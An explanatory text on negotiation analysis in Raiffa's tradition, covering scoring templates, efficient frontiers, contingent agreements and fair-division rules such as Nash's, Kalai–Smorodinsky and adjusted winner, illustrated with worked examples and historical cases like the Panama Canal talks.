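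The last step is to convert the BATNA into a minimum score. If the talks fail, an arbitrator will write the contract. The union expects a 4 percent raise, two officers in half the cars and two weeks of vacation, which together score 42. It sees an even chance that the arbitrator will also reinstate the suspended officers without back pay, which would add 16 points, so arbitration scores 50 on average. But arbitration would take a year, and the members would dislike the delay about as much as losing a third week of vacation, which is worth 6 points. The union should therefore refuse any contract that scores below 44.

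A union that dreads the worse award would set a lower minimum, like the risk-averse plaintiff in the lawsuit. Sometimes the fallback has consequences that are not on the template, such as years of bad feeling after a strike. The negotiators can then look for a contract on the template that they would find just as acceptable as the fallback, and use its score as their minimum.

### When the points cannot be added

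Adding points makes sense only if the issues do not interact in the party's preferences. The formal condition, mutual preferential independence, requires the party to rank the possible resolutions of any group of issues the same way however the remaining issues are settled. Ralph Keeney and Raiffa set out the theory in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). With three or more issues, this condition and some technical assumptions guarantee that additive points can represent the party's preferences. With two issues, a further condition on the trade-offs between them is necessary.

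The condition can easily fail. Suppose the template also includes hiring fifty more officers. If the city hires them, it would prefer two officers in each car, because partners can back each other up. If it doesn't, it would prefer one, because pairs would leave some districts without a patrol. Scoring the two issues separately cannot represent these preferences, because the staffing option with more points would rank higher whether or not the city hires. The remedy is to treat staffing and hiring as a single issue with four resolutions, one for each combination, and score each one.

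A violation of the independence assumption is harder to notice when no single preference reverses. Officers who have their weekends free might choose more pay over a third week of vacation, while officers who work weekends would choose the week. Both groups want more pay and more vacation, but how much of one they would give up for the other depends on their schedule. Spector (1993), in *Supporting Negotiations*, writes that the assumption is very difficult to satisfy in practice and that analysts must judge whether a problem comes close enough.

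### Even swaps

*Smart Choices* (1999), which Raiffa wrote with his former doctoral students John Hammond and Ralph Keeney, describes even swaps, a way of comparing options without weights. The decision maker changes one feature of an option and works out what change in another feature would exactly make up for it. She repeats this until the options differ in only one respect.

The union can compare contracts A and B in this way, using pay to compensate for everything else:

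1. A has two weeks of vacation and B has three. The members would give up half a percentage point of their raise for the extra week. A with three weeks and a 3.5 percent raise is therefore as good as the original A, and the two contracts no longer differ on vacation.
2. B dismisses the suspended officers and A reinstates them without back pay. The members would accept 4 percent instead of 6 to have them back, so B becomes a 4 percent contract with reinstatement.
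3. A puts two officers in 80 percent of cars and B in 50 percent. To accept the lower figure, the members would want their raise under A to go from 3.5 to 4.75 percent.

The contracts now differ only in pay, at 4.75 percent for A and 4 percent for B, so the union prefers A. These answers match the points in the table, but a real union's answers often would not, which would be a reason to ask the members again.

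With even swaps, people do not have to say how important an issue is in general, which they find hard to do consistently. The method also works when issues interact, because the members judge each swap with the rest of the contract in view. But it becomes laborious when the offers keep changing, because each new proposal requires another series of swaps, whereas a negotiator with a scoring table can evaluate it in seconds. Preferences recorded in a scoring table are also easier to give to a mediator or enter into software. Even swaps are probably the better check for two or three serious final offers.

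### The Panama Canal talks

In the 1970s, American officials scored possible agreements before several real negotiations. The treaty of 1903 had given the United States rights over the Panama Canal in perpetuity, and Panama wanted a new treaty. Kelly and Peterson (1975), in *Decision Theory Research*, summarize their consulting firm Decisions and Designs' work on the talks, which was part of a Pentagon research program. Intelligence analysts supporting the American negotiators thought that bargaining over one issue at a time tended to break down over legal and historical arguments. They proposed comparing whole treaties and looking for those worth as much as possible to both countries. They reasoned that both countries would be more likely to accept such a treaty and comply with it.

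The analysts gave each issue a weight and a scale of values for each country. They then calculated which treaties were efficient and marked the point at which the two countries did equally well. Kelly and Peterson use the treaty's duration as an example. For the United States, any term of fifty years or more was worth all the points available for duration, and shorter terms were worth gradually less. American negotiators could accept a fifty-year term instead of a perpetual one without losing any points, and could accept a shorter term in return for something they valued more.

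Spector explains that in these projects the analysts elicited values from the American negotiators, built the model and reported the results back to them. In Raiffa's 1982 account of the Panama case, the American side supplied Panama's values too. The CIA also tried a different kind of forecast for Henry Kissinger, who, according to a CIA memorandum, saw top-level policymaking as a matter of complicated bets and wanted intelligence to supply the odds. The agency wrote him three experimental papers, one of them on how Panama would react in the canal talks. An adviser in Raiffa's tradition needs both this kind of estimate of what the other side will do and the scoring model's estimate of what it wants.

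Kelly and Peterson write that the model was a valuable tool for the American teams and that senior authorities accepted it. They were contractors reporting to their sponsors, and they do not compare the talks with any conducted without a model. According to the State Department's documentary history, the chief American negotiator, Ellsworth Bunker, worked through a series of "threshold agreements". This looks closer to the step-by-step method that the analysts had criticized than to a comparison of whole treaties. In 1975 the talks were stuck on the treaty's duration, Panama's share of the revenue, the land for American bases, and an American demand for a renewable lease on that land. Under the treaties of 1977, the United States gave up the canal at the end of 1999 but kept a lasting right to defend its neutrality. The analysts' method would favor trading years of control for security in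 this way, but experienced diplomats could have found the same trade without scoring the issues, so the outcome is weak evidence that the model helped.

### The Philippine bases and the oil tankers

Jacob Ulvila, another decision analyst, described how the American team prepared in 1978 to negotiate over American military bases in the Philippines, in work that Spector summarizes. A facilitator asked the American negotiators for their own preferences and then for the preferences they expected their Filipino counterparts to have. Ulvila built a scoring model for each side. The negotiators weighted the issues, rated each side's position on each one, and rated a compromise between the two positions. Ulvila could then test many packages and find a range of them in which both sides would do well. He could also explain why a package was efficient by tracing it to the issues that each side weighted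 heavily. The two governments amended their bases agreement in January 1979, but nobody can tell what the Americans would have signed without the models.

In 1978, Ulvila and Warren Snider helped prepare another American team for a conference on oil tanker safety and pollution. Many countries would attend, so the Americans played the parts of 21 of them. To simplify the task, the analysts assumed that the countries would agree on how well each proposal met each criterion, such as cost or cleaner seas, and would differ only in how much weight they gave each criterion. From the exercise, the team learned which issues were likely to be contentious and why one of its strategies would probably not produce an agreement. The exercise also helped the team develop compromises. Even rough scores are useful for this kind of warning, because a team can drop a hopeless proposal before defending it in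 public.

### How scoring goes wrong

A common mistake is to weight issues by their general importance. Suppose the city persuades the union to narrow the range of raises on the template to between 3.5 and 4 percent. That difference is worth only 6 points on the union's original scale, so the correct weight for pay would now be about 9 out of 100. If the union's negotiators keep the weight at 40 because they still feel pay is the most important issue, they will value half a percentage point of pay more than the entire swing on patrol cars, which is worth 30. They might then give up the staffing their members want for a very small raise.

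Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber (1993) found that people adjusted their weights too little when the experimenters changed the range of outcomes. Gregory Fischer (1995) compared several ways of asking for weights and found that direct ratings of importance changed least with the range, swing weights changed more, and explicit trade-offs between two issues changed most. Raiffa's swing question is therefore much better than asking "How important is pay?" but does not remove the problem.

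How the parties divide the issues also affects the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) found that people gave an objective more total weight when the researchers split it into parts. If a police template lists starting pay, maximum pay and overtime separately but safety on one line, the negotiators may overvalue pay without noticing.

The scores for the other side are even less reliable, because the negotiators have to guess them. Spector warns of cultural bias in such guesses. Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie (1990) found that most negotiators in their experiments initially assumed that the other side's interests were directly opposed to their own. A team that assumes this will score the other side's preferences as the reverse of its own, so the model will contain few possible trades.

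The Panama negotiations show how much can depend on an analyst's guess. Kelly and Peterson see an advantage in the model's separation of legal and "ethical-historical" matters from the value of each issue, since this helped negotiators avoid getting stuck. However, Panama bitterly opposed the perpetuity clause in the 1903 treaty, and in 1975 it objected that the American demand for a renewable lease on the bases would in effect preserve that clause. This grievance was part of why the treaty's duration mattered to Panama. An analyst who considered only the number of years would have underestimated how much Panama valued an American concession on duration.

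Public statements are a poor substitute for inside knowledge because governments make them partly to influence the talks. Spector modeled the financial issues at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development by coding public statements by the United States, the European Community and the developing countries about their priorities. He concluded that the United States would have to move furthest to reach a compromise, but his scores may reflect the parties' bargaining positions as much as their interests. He did the analysis after the conference, so it did not test whether the method could have predicted the outcome.

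Spector answers such criticisms by saying that decision analysis was never meant to give exact results and that ranking the options for the negotiator is enough. Research on weights partly supports him. Paul Schoemaker and Carter Waid (1982) compared five ways of setting weights and found that the weights differed, but the resulting models predicted people's overall judgments about equally well, except for equal weights, which did worse. A ranking can still change when two options are close. If the union moved 10 points of weight from patrol cars to pay, contract A would fall to 66 and contract B would rise to 68. An analyst should therefore vary the weights and tell the client which conclusions stay the same.

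### How accurately negotiators score for someone else

It is hard to check whether a negotiator has scored her own preferences correctly, because nobody else knows what they are. Ewa Roszkowska, Tomasz Wachowicz and Gregory Kersten avoided this problem by studying agents. In their experiments, students negotiated online through a system called Inspire on behalf of a fictional client, such as a musician signing a contract with an entertainment company. The students read a description of what the client wanted, with a diagram showing how much each issue and option mattered. They then assigned points, and the researchers compared these with the client's preferences.

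Many of the students' scoring systems did not follow the instructions, and some put options in the wrong order. In *How Do I Tell You What I Want?* (2019), Wachowicz, Kersten and Roszkowska also examined how such errors affect an agent's understanding of the negotiation. If an agent has the client's priorities wrong, the software may show a loss for the client as a gain, and the agent may report a poor contract as a success. The same researchers (2018) studied agents' tendency to use round numbers, which can make the recorded preferences less precise than those the client expressed.

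These were students with little at stake, so their error rates may not carry over to professionals. But their task was easier than most professionals' because the client had already worked out what he wanted and shown it to them in a diagram. A union negotiator has to discover her members' preferences before she can record them, and the way she asks matters. Kelly and Peterson report an early finding by their firm that asking people to rate outcomes directly was more promising than asking them to choose between imaginary gambles.

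### When the principals disagree

The students each had one client with one set of preferences, but a union negotiator represents thousands of members who want different things. Raiffa notes that nations are not monolithic either, so a government has to coordinate its internal negotiation with the external one. Averaging the members' scores can be misleading. For example, a union might have three equally large groups, each of which would reject any contract that scores below 44 on its own scale. A contract with generous benefits for veterans scores 90 for the veterans and 40 for each other group, an average of about 57. Another contract scores 50 for everyone. The first contract has the higher average, but two-thirds of the members would vote against it.

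The negotiator does better to keep a separate score sheet for each group and check whether a contract meets enough of their minimums to be ratified. This requires candor from people who may be competing for influence. The teaching notes for a similar police exercise, the Program on Negotiation's *Labor Relations Role-Play*, raise the question of how much authority the negotiators have and how they can reduce the risk of a revolt by their own side.

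Spector recommends that an outside facilitator interview the main decision makers and then bring them together to build the model. The facilitator asks them to compare items two at a time, for example whether two weights look right relative to each other, and the group argues about the answers. Officials who have disagreed for weeks about a "tough" or a "flexible" line may find that they differ only on the weight of one issue. In Spector's view, decision makers often learn more from building the model than from its calculations. They may also find that they disagree about what their own side wants, which is much better to learn before they meet the other side.

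## Finding agreements that both sides prefer

A union that has scored its template can rank every contract by its own preferences, but it needs the city's scores to know which contracts the city would also prefer. Under Raiffa's ideal of full, open, truthful exchange, anyone can combine the two sets of scores and calculate the efficient agreements.

### The frontier of a small negotiation

Suppose two companies, A and B, are ending a joint venture and have to divide its three sales territories. The north is worth 60 points to A, the middle 30 and the south 10. The north is worth 10 points to B, the middle 30 and the south 60. The companies can split a territory, and half of it is worth half the points.

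If they split every territory down the middle, each scores 50. If A takes the north and B takes the other two, A scores 60 and B scores 90. If A takes the north and the middle, A scores 90 and B scores 60. Both companies prefer either of these deals to the even split. There are eight ways to hand out whole territories:

| A takes | B takes | A's score | B's score | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
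| Nothing | All three | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| North | Middle, south | 60 | 90 | Yes |
| North, middle | South | 90 | 60 | Yes |
| All three | Nothing | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Middle | North, south | 30 | 70 | No |
| North, south | Middle | 70 | 30 | No |
| South | North, middle | 10 | 40 | No |
| Middle, south | North | 40 | 10 | No |

Both companies can improve on each of the last four. For example, if A has only the middle, A can swap it for the north, which raises A from 30 to 60 and B from 70 to 90.

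On a graph with A's score along the bottom and B's score up the side, the efficient frontier starts at the top left, where B has everything. It slopes gently down to 60 for A and 90 for B as A acquires the north, because B loses one point for every six that A gains. As the middle changes hands, it falls one point for each point A gains, reaching 90 and 60. It then drops steeply to 100 and 0, because A gains only 10 points from the south while B loses 60. The even split lies well inside this curve. Dividing only the middle gives each company 75.

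Every point on the frontier divides at most one territory. If a court would split all three territories in half after failed talks, each company has a reservation value of 50. The companies would then consider only the part of the frontier where each gets at least 50, which runs from 50 for A and about 92 for B to about 92 for A and 50 for B. Where they should settle within that range is a question of fairness.

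### Weights and ratios

The general method is to give each side's score a weight, add the two weighted scores, and find the agreement with the highest total. If A's weight is λ, a number between 0 and 1, the total is

λ × (A's score) + (1 − λ) × (B's score).

Because the points are additive, the analyst can settle one issue at a time. With a weight of 0.8 on A's points and 0.2 on B's, the north adds 48 to the weighted total if A gets it and 2 if B does. The middle adds 24 or 6, and the south 8 or 12. A therefore gets the north and the middle, B gets the south, and their scores are 90 and 60. As A's weight rises from 0 to 1, the north goes to A at 1/7, the middle at 1/2 and the south at 6/7, which produces the four efficient rows of the table. At each of those three weights, the weighted total is the same however the two sides divide the territory in question, so dividing it gives the efficient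 agreements between neighbouring rows.

When both weights are above zero, the chosen agreement must be efficient. Any agreement that was better for one company and no worse for the other would have a higher weighted total, so the analyst would have chosen it instead.

The analyst can get the same list more quickly by dividing A's points for each territory by B's. The ratios are 6 for the north, 1 for the middle and 1/6 for the south. The analyst starts with B owning everything and gives territories to A, highest ratio first, so that A always gains as much as possible for each point B gives up.

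Raiffa's larger version is Nelson versus Amstore, a negotiation between a maker of store equipment and a big retailer. A class version from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) has five prices, two designs, seven completion times and two possible installers, for a total of 140 possible contracts. A computer can score and plot them all. With weights, it needs to compare only the resolutions within each issue, 16 in total. On an issue with several resolutions, such as completion time, the analyst can treat each step from one resolution to the next as a separate item with its own ratio.

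MIT OpenCourseWare's *Assignment #4* reports that, in experience with simulated negotiations, students find the frontier much harder to reach when they have only their own side's scores, though training helps.

### When the items cannot be divided

In the territory example, using weights produces all the efficient ways of dividing whole territories. With more items, this method usually leaves some out. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 6* presents a problem of Raiffa's in which Janet and Marty have to divide 20 items, as they might in an estate or a divorce, and there are 1,048,576 ways to do it. Each person spreads 100 points over the items. The analyst starts with Marty owning everything and transfers items to Janet in order of the ratio of their points.

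After seven items Janet has 42 points and Marty has 77.5. Giving her the next one, item 13, which is worth 25 points to her and 18 to him, raises her score to 67 and lowers his to 59.5. But if Janet takes item 13 and leaves Marty item 16, which is worth 4.5 to her and 3 to him, each scores exactly 62.5. This division is efficient, because no other division of whole items is better for one of them without being worse for the other. The ratio method never produces it, because item 16 has a higher ratio than item 13 (1.5 against about 1.39) and so always goes to Janet first.

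No choice of weights produces the equal division, because any weights that favor Janet enough to give her item 13 also give her item 16. On the graph, the equal division lies just inside the straight line between the two divisions on either side of it, and a weighted total can find only points on the outer edge, which Raiffa calls extreme-efficient. If Janet and Marty could share item 13, they could reach a point on that line where each scores about 62.6. Since they can't, an analyst who wants every efficient division needs another method, such as setting a minimum score for Marty and finding the division that meets it and gives Janet the most.

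### Differences that produce joint gains

Companies A and B can both do well because their priorities differ. If both had valued the territories at 60, 30 and 10, every division would have given them 100 points in total, and one could have gained only at the other's expense. Raiffa states the general rule as "differences beget joint gains" and also applies it to attitudes to time and risk.

Suppose a buyer owes a seller $100,000. He pays 15 percent interest on his loans, and she earns 5 percent on her savings. If he pays her $110,000 in a year instead, he avoids taking out a loan that would have cost him $115,000 to repay. She gets $110,000, whereas $100,000 in savings would have grown to only $105,000. Each is $5,000 better off at the end of the year, as long as she can rely on him to pay.

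Raiffa illustrates risk sharing with the case of Mr. George, who has the right to drill for oil at a site but is short of cash. The venture could lose as much as $70,000 or make as much as $200,000. George approaches an investor, Mr. Lloyd, and the two have to agree on how to share the money in each of five possible outcomes. George wants Lloyd to bear most of the loss from a dry hole, and Lloyd will want a larger share of the profits in return. Raiffa's reason for leaving George some of the loss is to keep him honest. Under one plan, George might value his share the same as a sure $5,000, and Lloyd might value his the same as a sure $13,000. That plan may still be inefficient, because a different split of the same five outcomes could raise both figures.

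George and Lloyd also disagree about the odds. George thinks the $200,000 outcome has a 10 percent chance, and Lloyd thinks it has 5 percent. An extra $1,000 for George in that outcome is therefore worth $100 to him on average and costs Lloyd only $50.

### Turning a disagreement into a payment

In the lawsuit, optimistic forecasts kept the parties from settling. A contingent agreement, in which a payment depends on a future event, can make differing forecasts a reason to agree. Suppose a woman is selling her business, and its largest customer will decide next year whether to renew its contract. She thinks renewal is 80 percent likely, and the buyer thinks it is 30 percent likely. She will not sell for less than $940,000 and he will not pay more than $930,000, so they cannot agree on a fixed price.

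The buyer then offers a $100,000 bonus if the customer renews. On average, she expects the bonus to be worth $80,000 to her, and he expects it to cost him $30,000. If they agree on $880,000 plus the bonus, she expects to receive $960,000 and he expects to pay $910,000. Each expects to do $20,000 better than his or her limit.

A contingent offer can also expose a bluff. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 5*, the owner of a company claims that its profits are almost certain to reach $10 million. Both sides agree that the company is worth $18 million if they do. The buyer offers to add $1 million to the price if profits reach $10 million and to take off $5 million if they don't. The owner gains from this on average only if the chance of success is above five in six. An owner who turns it down may dislike risk or may not believe the forecast.

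These agreements need an event that neither side can manipulate. The buyer of the business will be running it when the customer decides whether to renew, so he could save $100,000 by neglecting the renewal. The negotiators also have to think of making such an agreement. Laura Kray, Leigh Thompson and Allan Lind argue in *It's a Bet!* (2005) that people are most likely to build contingent agreements when they thoroughly explore how to use their differences. They expect this to be less likely when a negotiator's concern for the relationship and her accountability for the result are out of balance.

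### Whether the gain is real

The seller's estimate of 80 percent and the buyer's estimate of 30 percent cannot both be right. The bonus also only transfers money from him to her. If the true chance is 50 percent, the bonus is worth $50,000 to her on average and costs him the same amount.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) distinguishes trades based on tastes from trades based on beliefs. The Global Network for Advanced Management (2015) illustrates this with a woman who trades an apple for a banana. Nobody can convince her that she is wrong to like bananas, but someone who bets on a price may well regret it. The usual condition is that both parties must prefer the trade. Gilboa and colleagues therefore add that there must be some single forecast that would make both parties want the trade if they both held it.

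The sale of the business can pass or fail this test with the same terms. Suppose the business is worth $1,000,000 to the buyer with the customer's contract and $900,000 without it, while keeping it is worth $960,000 and $860,000 to the seller in the same two cases. Given their forecasts, these values produce his limit of $930,000 and hers of $940,000. If the customer renews, the buyer pays $980,000 for something worth $1,000,000 to him and $960,000 to her. If not, he pays $880,000 for something worth $900,000 to him and $860,000 to her. Each gains $20,000 either way. The business was worth more to him in both cases, and the bonus let them agree on a sale without agreeing on whether the customer would renew.

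Now suppose that the bonus depends on an election with no bearing on the business. Whatever the result, the business is worth $930,000 to him and $940,000 to her, so the sale transfers it to the person who values it less. If the bonus is paid, he loses $50,000 and she gains $40,000. Otherwise he gains $50,000 and she loses $60,000. Their combined loss is $10,000 in both cases, so they could not both want the deal if they agreed on the odds. They both sign because she thinks the bonus is likely and he thinks it is unlikely.

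Many contingent deals combine a real gain with a bet. In MIT OpenCourseWare's exercise *Jessie Jumpshot*, an athlete will not sign for less than $2.1 million and a team will not pay more than $3 million. She thinks the team has a 60 percent chance of winning the title, and the team thinks it has a 10 percent chance. Each dollar of a bonus for winning therefore has an expected value of 60 cents to her and an expected cost of 10 cents to the team, so the ratio method ranks the bonus ahead of salary. With a $10 million bonus and no salary, she expects $3.9 million more than her minimum, and the team expects to pay $2 million less than its maximum.

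That deal passes the test, because if both thought the team had a 25 percent chance of winning, she would still expect to gain $400,000 and the team $500,000. Under any shared forecast, their expected gains total $900,000, the distance between their limits. The other $5 million in expected gains exists only because their forecasts differ. An adviser should tell the athlete this and remind her that she earns nothing if the team loses. Her agent has a separate reason to steer her away from the bonus, since the agent's 5 percent comes only from her salary.

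Gilboa and Samuelson point out in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that their earlier definition of the test may be too strict for people who do not have definite probabilities in mind. The test still works well as a check on any contingent clause, because the adviser only has to ask whether the deal would make sense if the two sides agreed about the future.

### How reasonable concessions end in an inefficient deal

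Negotiators often miss gains that do not depend on forecasts. For example, if A and B both began by demanding everything and then gave ground evenly on each territory, they could easily end up with 50 points each. Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises Report*, cite an experiment in which only 10 percent of 90 pairs reached an efficient agreement. They argue that rational people can reach an inefficient deal and then sensibly decline to improve it.

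Their example is invented, though they say its reasoning matches what a union negotiator told them. A union and a company are negotiating a salary and the number of widgets that workers must make before they earn a bonus. The union's analyst finds five packages that its team likes equally, from $5,100 with 1,200 widgets to $6,600 with 4,200. He doesn't know the company's trade-offs, but he can put rough limits on them, and he concludes that $5,200 with 1,800 widgets is inefficient for any trade-offs within those limits. He recommends $6,100 with 3,500.

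The senior negotiator offers $5,200 with 1,800 anyway. It is a visible concession on salary, so the company cannot dismiss it. She can also move later to another of the five packages, which the company would see as a new concession although the union would lose nothing. The analyst suggests a smaller concession closer to the frontier. She replies that small concessions invite small ones in return, and when she asks whether he can promise a better result that way, he can't.

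| Union offers | Company offers |
|---|---|
| $7,000; 1,200 widgets | $3,400; 5,100 widgets |
| $5,200; 1,800 widgets | $4,000; 4,500 widgets |
| $5,200; 2,700 widgets | $4,400; 4,100 widgets |

The two sides settle near the midpoint of their last two offers, at $4,700 and 3,300 widgets. The analyst then learns the company's trade-offs, finds that the settlement is inefficient and proposes alternatives that both sides should prefer. The company's team objects that the trade-off he calculated is an average of its members' opinions. The members argue about whether it is really 2.7 and realize they cannot give an exact value. The union's team reacts in much the same way, and both sides keep the original deal.

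Kersten and Noronha argue that keeping an inefficient settlement can be rational. Reopening the talks might endanger what the parties have already achieved, and the negotiators have other problems that need their time. The efficient frontier also depends on preferences that nobody can state precisely, so a modest change in the company's trade-offs could make the same settlement efficient. In one experiment they cite, students who saw an efficient alternative did not want to move to it.

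Kersten and Noronha's own mathematics limits this defense. They prove that if each side's points rise in proportion to what it gets, and the two sides' trade-offs differ, then no agreement in the interior of the range is efficient. A and B meet these conditions, so splitting all three territories is inefficient even if their points are somewhat inaccurate. Each could gain 25 points by dividing only the middle territory, which would justify another meeting. The company's case is closer, but even its team ranked one of the analyst's alternatives clearly above the settlement. Keeping the settlement was rational only if the drawbacks of reopening the talks would have outweighed that improvement, and Kersten and Noronha measure neither.

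They conclude that software should not restrict negotiators to efficient offers. Gregory Kersten and G. R. Mallory went further in *Rational Inefficient Compromises in Negotiation* (1998), questioning the assumption that rational negotiators should accept any improvement a mediator or computer finds for them. They would rather the software guided users through a sound process and showed them their inconsistencies.

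## Choosing a fair agreement among the efficient ones

Companies A and B cannot use efficiency alone to choose a point on the frontier, because every move along it helps one of them and hurts the other. Theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a point, and they defend each rule by listing conditions they think a fair choice should meet.

A still values the north, middle and south at 60, 30 and 10 points, and B values them at 10, 30 and 60. Suppose that failed talks would leave A with 40 points and B with 20, perhaps because A could run a business alone more easily than B. The companies would then consider the part of the frontier from 40 points for A and 93.3 for B to 96.7 for A and 20 for B. With these figures, all the rules below give the north to A and the south to B, but they divide the middle differently.

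### Nash's product of gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their minimums. If A scores a and B scores b, the product is (a − 40)(b − 20). When only the split of the middle territory varies, the two scores add up to 150, so the product equals (a − 40)(130 − a). It is highest when a is 85, halfway between 40 and 130. B then scores 65, each company gains 45 points, and A receives five-sixths of the middle territory.

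Nash did not start from the product. He listed four conditions and proved that this is the only rule that meets them all:

- efficiency, as defined earlier;
- symmetry, meaning that two sides in interchangeable positions gain equally;
- scale invariance, meaning that the agreement stays the same if one side measures its satisfaction in different units or from a different zero;
- independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that if some agreements become impossible but the chosen one does not, the choice stays the same.

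The territory example shows how the conditions lead to the answer. No division gives the companies a combined score above 150, so their gains never add up to more than 90. In a simpler negotiation where any two gains adding up to 90 or less were possible, the companies' positions would be identical, so efficiency and symmetry would give each of them 45. The real territories allow only some of those agreements, but gains of 45 each are still possible, so independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps that agreement as the choice. In other negotiations, the frontier may be steeper or flatter at the chosen agreement. Scale invariance then lets the analyst stretch one side's scale until the gains are equal and repeat the argument.

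### Equal proportions of potential

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published a rival rule in 1975. It gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other side got only its minimum. Here A could gain at most 56.7 points and B at most 73.3. The fraction is 90/130, or about 69 percent, and the scores are 79.2 for A and 70.8 for B.

Raiffa calls this fraction the proportion of potential, or POP, and looks for the agreement that makes the smaller of the two POPs as large as possible. When the parties can divide things finely, the two POPs are equal and the result is the same as Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Raiffa's version also works when they cannot. If A and B had to hand over whole territories, only two efficient divisions would satisfy both parties' minimums. In the first, A scores 60 and B scores 90, so A gets 40 percent of its potential and B gets all of it. In the second,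 A scores 90 and B scores 60, so A gets all of its potential and B gets 57 percent. Raiffa's rule selects the second because its smaller POP is higher.

A supporter of Nash would still prefer 85 and 65 to 79.2 and 70.8, because the change raises A's gain by 15 percent and lowers B's by only 11 percent. A supporter of Kalai and Smorodinsky would answer that this leaves A with 79 percent of its potential gain and B with 61 percent, although neither has done anything to deserve the difference.

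### Raiffa's balanced increments

Raiffa's own rule, which grew out of his early work on arbitration, reaches the frontier in stages. Suppose the companies toss a coin, and the winner takes its best outcome while the loser gets its minimum. On average A would score 68.3, halfway between its minimum of 40 and its best of 96.7, and B would score 56.7. Both could do better by agreeing than by tossing the coin, so Raiffa treats these averages as their new minimums and repeats the step.

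A can get at most 90.6 if B is guaranteed 56.7, and B can get at most 81.7 if A is guaranteed 68.3. The midpoints between each side's guarantee and maximum are 79.4 for A and 69.2 for B. One more step gives 80.1 and 69.9, which is on the frontier. *On the allocation of multiple divisible assets to players with different utilities* (2014) shows that for divisible assets the process ends after a finite number of steps, as it does here, unless the answer falls exactly on a corner of the frontier.

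In his 2002 book, Raiffa gives "The Raiffa Solution" as another name for "The Balanced-Increment Solution." Theorists use "Raiffa solution" for both the halving process above and a smoother procedure in which the parties move by tiny steps and continuously recalculate their potential gains. In both, each side gains at every step in proportion to what it could still gain, so "balanced increments" describes either. The smooth procedure ends at 80.7 and 69.3, less than a point from where the halving process ends.

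Both procedures satisfy Nash's first three conditions but not independence of irrelevant alternatives. The halving process is also consistent over time. If the companies signed an interim deal at 68.3 and 56.7 and resumed negotiating a month later, the rule would lead them to the same final agreement.

| Rule | A's score | B's score | A's share of the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 85 | 65 | 83 percent |
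| Raiffa, by halving | 80.1 | 69.9 | 67 percent |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 79.2 | 70.8 | 64 percent |

### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Suppose a competition regulator forbids B from owning any of the north or more than two-thirds of the middle, so that B can score at most 80. Nobody had proposed giving B more than that, and Nash's answer is still 85 and 65. But Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule depends on B's greatest possible gain, which has fallen from 73.3 to 60, so its answer moves from 79.2 and 70.8 to 83.7 and 66.3. B loses 4.5 points because the regulator ruled out agreements that the companies would not have chosen anyway.

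Raiffa explains Nash's condition by comparing the set of agreements to a menu. A diner who has chosen chicken over beef and fish should not switch to beef on learning that the fish has run out. But Raiffa questions whether the condition always holds. He and Luce had already described an exception in *Games and Decisions*. A customer in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak because he does not trust the kitchen. The waiter then tells him that snails and frog's legs are also available. He dislikes both, but he infers from them that the restaurant probably has a good cook, so he changes his order to steak.

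Bargainers may treat rejected options as information about what each side can reasonably expect. The regulator's ban reduces what B can hope for, so it seems natural that B should settle for less. Kalai and Smorodinsky therefore replace independence with monotonicity. If a change lets B do better at every score A might get, B should not end up worse off. Nash's rule violates this. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) describes a case in which Nash's rule gives each side 0.7. When more agreements become possible and none disappear, it gives them 0.8 and 0.65, so the second side ends up worse off.

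Nash's rule suits parties who want the result to depend only on the agreements they are seriously considering. It also suits an analyst who doubts that the template includes every option, because adding or deleting an extreme proposal will not change the result. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, or Raiffa's, a company could gain by getting its own ideal outcome onto the template. But parties who care about how far each has fallen short of its hopes will find those rules easier to accept.

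### The rich man and the poor man

All three rules are scale invariant, so none requires deciding whether a point means as much to A as to B. This is convenient because each party's points measure only its preferences among its own options. Raiffa returns to this question at the end of his chapter on fairness with what he calls the rich man/poor man dilemma.

In a simple version, a rich man and a poor man can share $1,000 if they agree how, and otherwise get nothing. To the rich man, each dollar is worth the same as the last. The poor man badly needs the first few hundred, and would take $250 for certain over anything less than an even chance of the whole $1,000. If his satisfaction is proportional to the square root of his share x, Nash's rule maximizes (1,000 − x)√x, which gives him $333. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives him $382, so the rich man gets most of the money under both rules.

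This is plausible as a forecast, since a man who cannot afford to lose $250 is in no position to hold out for $500, just as the frightened plaintiff in the lawsuit would accept a smaller settlement. But it seems perverse as a standard of fairness, because the poor man gets less precisely because he needs the money more. Giving his satisfaction more weight cannot correct this within the rules, since scale invariance means that multiplying his points by ten changes nothing. An arbitrator who wants to split the money equally, or to favor the poor man, has to compare the two men directly, by their dollars or their needs, and justify that comparison on grounds other than the scores.

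### Adjusted winner

The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor accept such a comparison in their procedure for dividing goods, adjusted winner. Each party spreads 100 points over the items, and the procedure treats 100 of A's points as equal to 100 of B's. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* describes the steps:

1. Each item goes to the party that gave it more points.
2. The party with the higher total then hands over items, or fractions of items, until the totals are equal. It starts with the item on which its own points are lowest relative to the other's.

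A wins the north with 60 points and B wins the south with 60. They tie on the middle, so each takes half and scores 75. The procedure stops at the point on the ratio list, the same list that produces the frontier, where the two scores are equal.

The result is efficient, equitable (both parties get the same number of points) and envy-free (neither would prefer the other's share). Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure*, proved that no other procedure that splits at most one item is always both efficient and equitable. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011), Raiffa promoted this procedure in his lectures.

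Adjusted winner does not account for what happens if the parties fail to agree. A would gain 35 points over its minimum and B would gain 55, so the side with the weaker fallback gains more. A company that could earn 40 points alone might reasonably refuse this split. The procedure suits divorces and estates better, because the parties have to divide the property somehow.

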